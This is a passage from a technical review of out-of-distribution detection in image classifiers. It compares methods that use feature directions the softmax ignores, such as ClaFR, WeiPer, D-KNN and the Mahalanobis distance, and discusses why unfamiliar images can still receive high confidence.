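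| Only directions that leave all logits unchanged | 66.4% | 92.2% |
| Low-variance directions | 64.1% | 71.6% |
| Low-variance directions plus the softmax-invariant one | 65.7% | 90.6% |

For far-OOD images, the ignored directions alone worked better than the whole vector and much better than the decisive part. For near-OOD images, the order was reversed, but the margins were small. A new kind of animal probably differs from known animals in features the classifier uses, whereas a texture may differ mostly in features it ignores.

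The last three rows compare the low-variance directions, of which there are about 1,536, with the 1,048 directions that leave all logits unchanged. The second set is smaller, yet it worked far better for detecting far-OOD images. Adding the softmax-invariant direction to the low-variance set closed most of the gap. Some of the useful information therefore lies in directions along which training features vary a lot but which don't affect the softmax output.

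Zöngür and colleagues also found that the softmax-invariant direction aligns with many high-variance feature directions, most closely with the one of highest variance. This weakens one version of the dominant-direction claim, because the highest-variance direction in this network's training features lies partly along a direction that cannot change the confidence. RankFeat's direction comes from a single image's feature map, so the finding does not directly apply to it.

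Their full method multiplies the cosine score by an energy score computed from the decisive part after rescaling its activations. It reached an AUROC of 84.2% on near-OOD and 97.0% on far-OOD images, compared with 81.4% and 96.5% for the rescaling method alone. The ignored part worked less well on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. Used alone, it averaged only 76.2% over four datasets, below the energy score's 84.9%, although it still reached 96.4% on Textures. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features, so with 1,000 classes the softmax may ignore as few as 281 directions, which might be one reason for the weak result.

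*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClaFR (classifier-based feature reconstruction), a method that needs no training images. ClaFR decomposes the class-vector matrix and keeps the leading directions that account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. It scales the feature vector to length 1, projects it onto these directions and uses the length of the projection as the score. The squared lengths of the projection and the discarded part add to 1, so a short projection means a large reconstruction error. NECO also uses the ratio of the projection's length to the feature vector's length, but takes its directions from the training features.

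On an ImageNet ResNet-50, ClaFR's AUROC averages 89.2% across five datasets, compared with 85.0% for the energy score and 83.6% for ViM. The averages printed in the paper for ClaFR and the energy score are slightly higher. The FPR95 was 41.8% for ClaFR and 68.4% for ViM. Wang and colleagues trained this network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, so the result may not carry over to ordinary cross-entropy training. It agrees with the finding that unfamiliar features align less well with the class vectors.

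### Why one ignored direction reveals little

In *WeiPer*, Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024) projected features onto random directions and often found nearly the same distribution for familiar and OOD images. They concluded that the informative directions lie near the class vectors. Their result seems to conflict with those of other methods, which found useful information in the residual subspace, because a random direction in a 10-class network with 512 features lies almost entirely in that subspace.

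The two results are compatible if each ignored direction carries a little information and a detector combines the information from hundreds of them. Suppose the features of familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed around zero along 500 independent directions, with a variance of 1 for familiar images and 1.3 for unfamiliar ones. The distance from zero along one direction has an AUROC of only 54%, but the sum of the squared distances along all 500 has an AUROC above 99%.

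WeiPer uses some of the feature directions that the classifier ignores. It adds random vectors to each class vector and averages the confidence over many altered last layers. In a network with few classes, most of each random vector lies in the residual subspace, so the altered logits depend on feature directions that don't affect the original logits. In one CIFAR-10 example, tilting a single class vector in this way cut the share of CIFAR-100 images above the threshold from 1.34% to 0.79%.

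### When training concentrates the features

Four recent studies examine what happens when most of the variation in the features lies in a few directions. They measure different kinds of failure, and only some of their results concern confidence.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that concentrating feature variance in the main directions makes differences in the other directions hard to detect. In a wide ResNet, the total variance in the main directions was 28 times the variance in the rest on CIFAR-10 and 490 times on CIFAR-100. Distances between feature vectors therefore depend almost entirely on the main directions. Suppose a familiar image is 1 away from its nearest training image in the main directions and 0.05 away in the others, while an unfamiliar image is 1 and 0.3 away. The total distances are 1.001 and 1.044, which are hard to tell apart, even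 though the distance in the other directions is six times as large for the unfamiliar image.

The D-KNN detector measures the nearest-neighbour distance separately in the two groups of directions, standardises each distance using its mean and spread on training images, and averages the two. For CIFAR-100 networks with MNIST digits as the OOD images, the FPR95 was as follows:

| Network | Confidence | Energy score | Ordinary nearest neighbour | D-KNN |
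|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 2.8% | 0.01% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 19.1% | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet | 82.9% | 62.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

The drop from 31.3% to 2.3% was an improvement in the nearest-neighbour distance. Peng and colleagues present it as correcting a blind spot that gives simple images high confidence, but confidence already rejected nearly all the digits on that network, and the energy score did even better. On DenseNet, confidence performed poorly and ordinary distance performed well, with D-KNN slightly worse than ordinary distance. Concentration may explain why a distance fails on some networks, but these results do not show that it causes overconfidence.

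Their noise experiment is closer to the rival explanation. With noisy CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD images, confidence had an AUROC of 79.7%, ordinary nearest-neighbour distance 93.4% and D-KNN 94.9%. The features contained evidence of the noise that confidence largely did not reflect, and ordinary distance captured most of it. However, the noisy photographs still show CIFAR-100 classes, so high confidence on them may be correct. On ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 from 57.1% to 54.6% but raised the FPR95 on Textures from 11.9% to 15.9%.

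*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. All classes of tissue slide share the look of a tissue slide, so features that recognise this look do not help separate the classes. The loss does little to preserve these features, and weight decay tends to remove them. A photograph of a street may then produce much the same features as a tissue slide.

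The effective rank measures how concentrated the features' variance is, and is roughly the number of directions that share it. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of household waste, varied much more within each class and had effective ranks of 308 and 79, with only five or six classes.

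Yang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the confidence scores of familiar and OOD images can differ. The limit is small if the two groups have similar features in the main directions and the last layer barely responds to the other directions. This result formalises the example of the cat and the fabric, but it doesn't prove that OOD images have features similar to those of familiar images in the main directions.

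Their measurements suggest that training does not erase all the evidence. In 38 of 40 training splits, OOD images had more energy outside the main directions than familiar images did. Detectors that use the part outside those directions also did better, both on OOD images from other domains and on new classes from the same domain, as the table shows. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. The arrows show the effect of a training method that aims to restore the lost directions.

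| Score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |
| Energy score | 52.7% → 41.7% | 73.9% → 67.5% |
| ViM | 26.4% → 15.7% | 70.1% → 60.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |

With ordinary training, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance had about half the error rate that confidence had on images from other domains. They had almost no advantage over confidence on new classes from the same domain, which fits the pattern Zöngür and colleagues found for near-OOD images.

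The training method uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on varied images without labels, as a teacher. It strips the teacher's features of the directions that separate the class means, and the ResNet is trained to predict what remains while also learning to classify. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to intervening on the ignored directions. The confidence score improved too. Because the softmax still responds to at most C − 1 directions, the method must also have changed the features within the class subspace. The experiment does not separate the effect of the teacher's more varied features from that of its knowledge of other domains.

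Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, examine a detector that gives low-variance directions more weight. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a class mean is

sum over i of (u_i·(h − μ_k))² / λ_i

where u_i is a direction of the scatter within classes and λ_i is the variance along it. A deviation of 0.3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 36 to the sum, while a deviation of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds only 1. Concentration therefore need not hide small deviations from this detector. For one vision transformer, the low-variance directions supplied most of the useful signal, but other models needed only a few of the high-variance ones.

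Janiak and colleagues found that, across models, detection was better when the product of two quantities was small: the number of directions in which nearby feature vectors spread, and the concentration of variance within classes, meaning how steeply it falls from the largest direction to the smallest. For a given number of directions, higher concentration therefore went with worse detection. But they also argue that compact classes can help when nearby vectors spread in few directions. When they rescaled feature lengths within a model, their selection rule favoured the highest value of the product for most models and the lowest for others. Concentration alone is therefore a poor predictor of detection. All their models were transformers, so none of this directly tests a convolutional network.

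Weighting directions by variance does not always work either. On the wide ResNet of Peng and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 100% of the MNIST digits at the usual threshold for CIFAR-100 images. This detector should have rejected the digits if they had stood out strongly in the low-variance directions.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for warning signs of a different failure, poor transfer to new classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze the features and fitted a new linear layer to the classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed widely in accuracy on the new classes. This accuracy was lower when the images of each CIFAR-10 class varied in fewer directions that matter for separating classes. They report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between this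 effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes for five architectures.

The study then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. Effective dimension and a related measure of compression correctly predicted which set would do better on new tasks in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the better set in only 37%. For corrupted images of known classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have many effective dimensions but generalise poorly, so more dimensions are not always better. The study measures how useful features are for learning new classes, so it does not show that a low effective dimension makes a network overconfident.

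### Why available information does not explain high confidence

If a detector succeeds by using the ignored directions, then the features contained evidence of unfamiliarity, but this does not explain why the confidence was high. In the example of the cat and the fabric, the confidence depends only on the nine coordinates in the class subspace, so replacing the fabric's residual part with the cat's would leave it at 0.997. Explaining the confidence requires explaining why a fabric gets the class coordinates of a cat.

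This objection shows that the ignored directions can't directly cause high logits, but they can still explain why nothing lowers the confidence. A classifier that also used the residual part could give the fabric a lower confidence without changing its class coordinates.

The Bayesian last layer of Kristiadi and colleagues becomes less confident as the residual part of the feature vector, which lies in the ignored directions, gets longer. This happens because its class vectors are most uncertain in directions that the training data hardly constrain. For example, suppose there are two classes, the logit is 6, and the weights have a variance of 0.1 in every ignored direction and no uncertainty elsewhere. The averaged confidence is then 0.997 for a residual part of length 1 and 0.81 for one of length 20. An ordinary last layer gives 0.998 in both cases, because it has no uncertainty in its weights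 and the residual part doesn't affect its output.

Yang and colleagues go further by offering a reason for the class coordinates themselves. If training removes the features that would distinguish a street from a tissue slide, the street can end up with the coordinates of a tissue class. Their teacher experiment is consistent with this, but it measures how well scores separate the two groups of images, not how confident the classifier is. A more direct test would compare the average confidence on OOD images before and after restoring the lost directions, with familiar images as a control.
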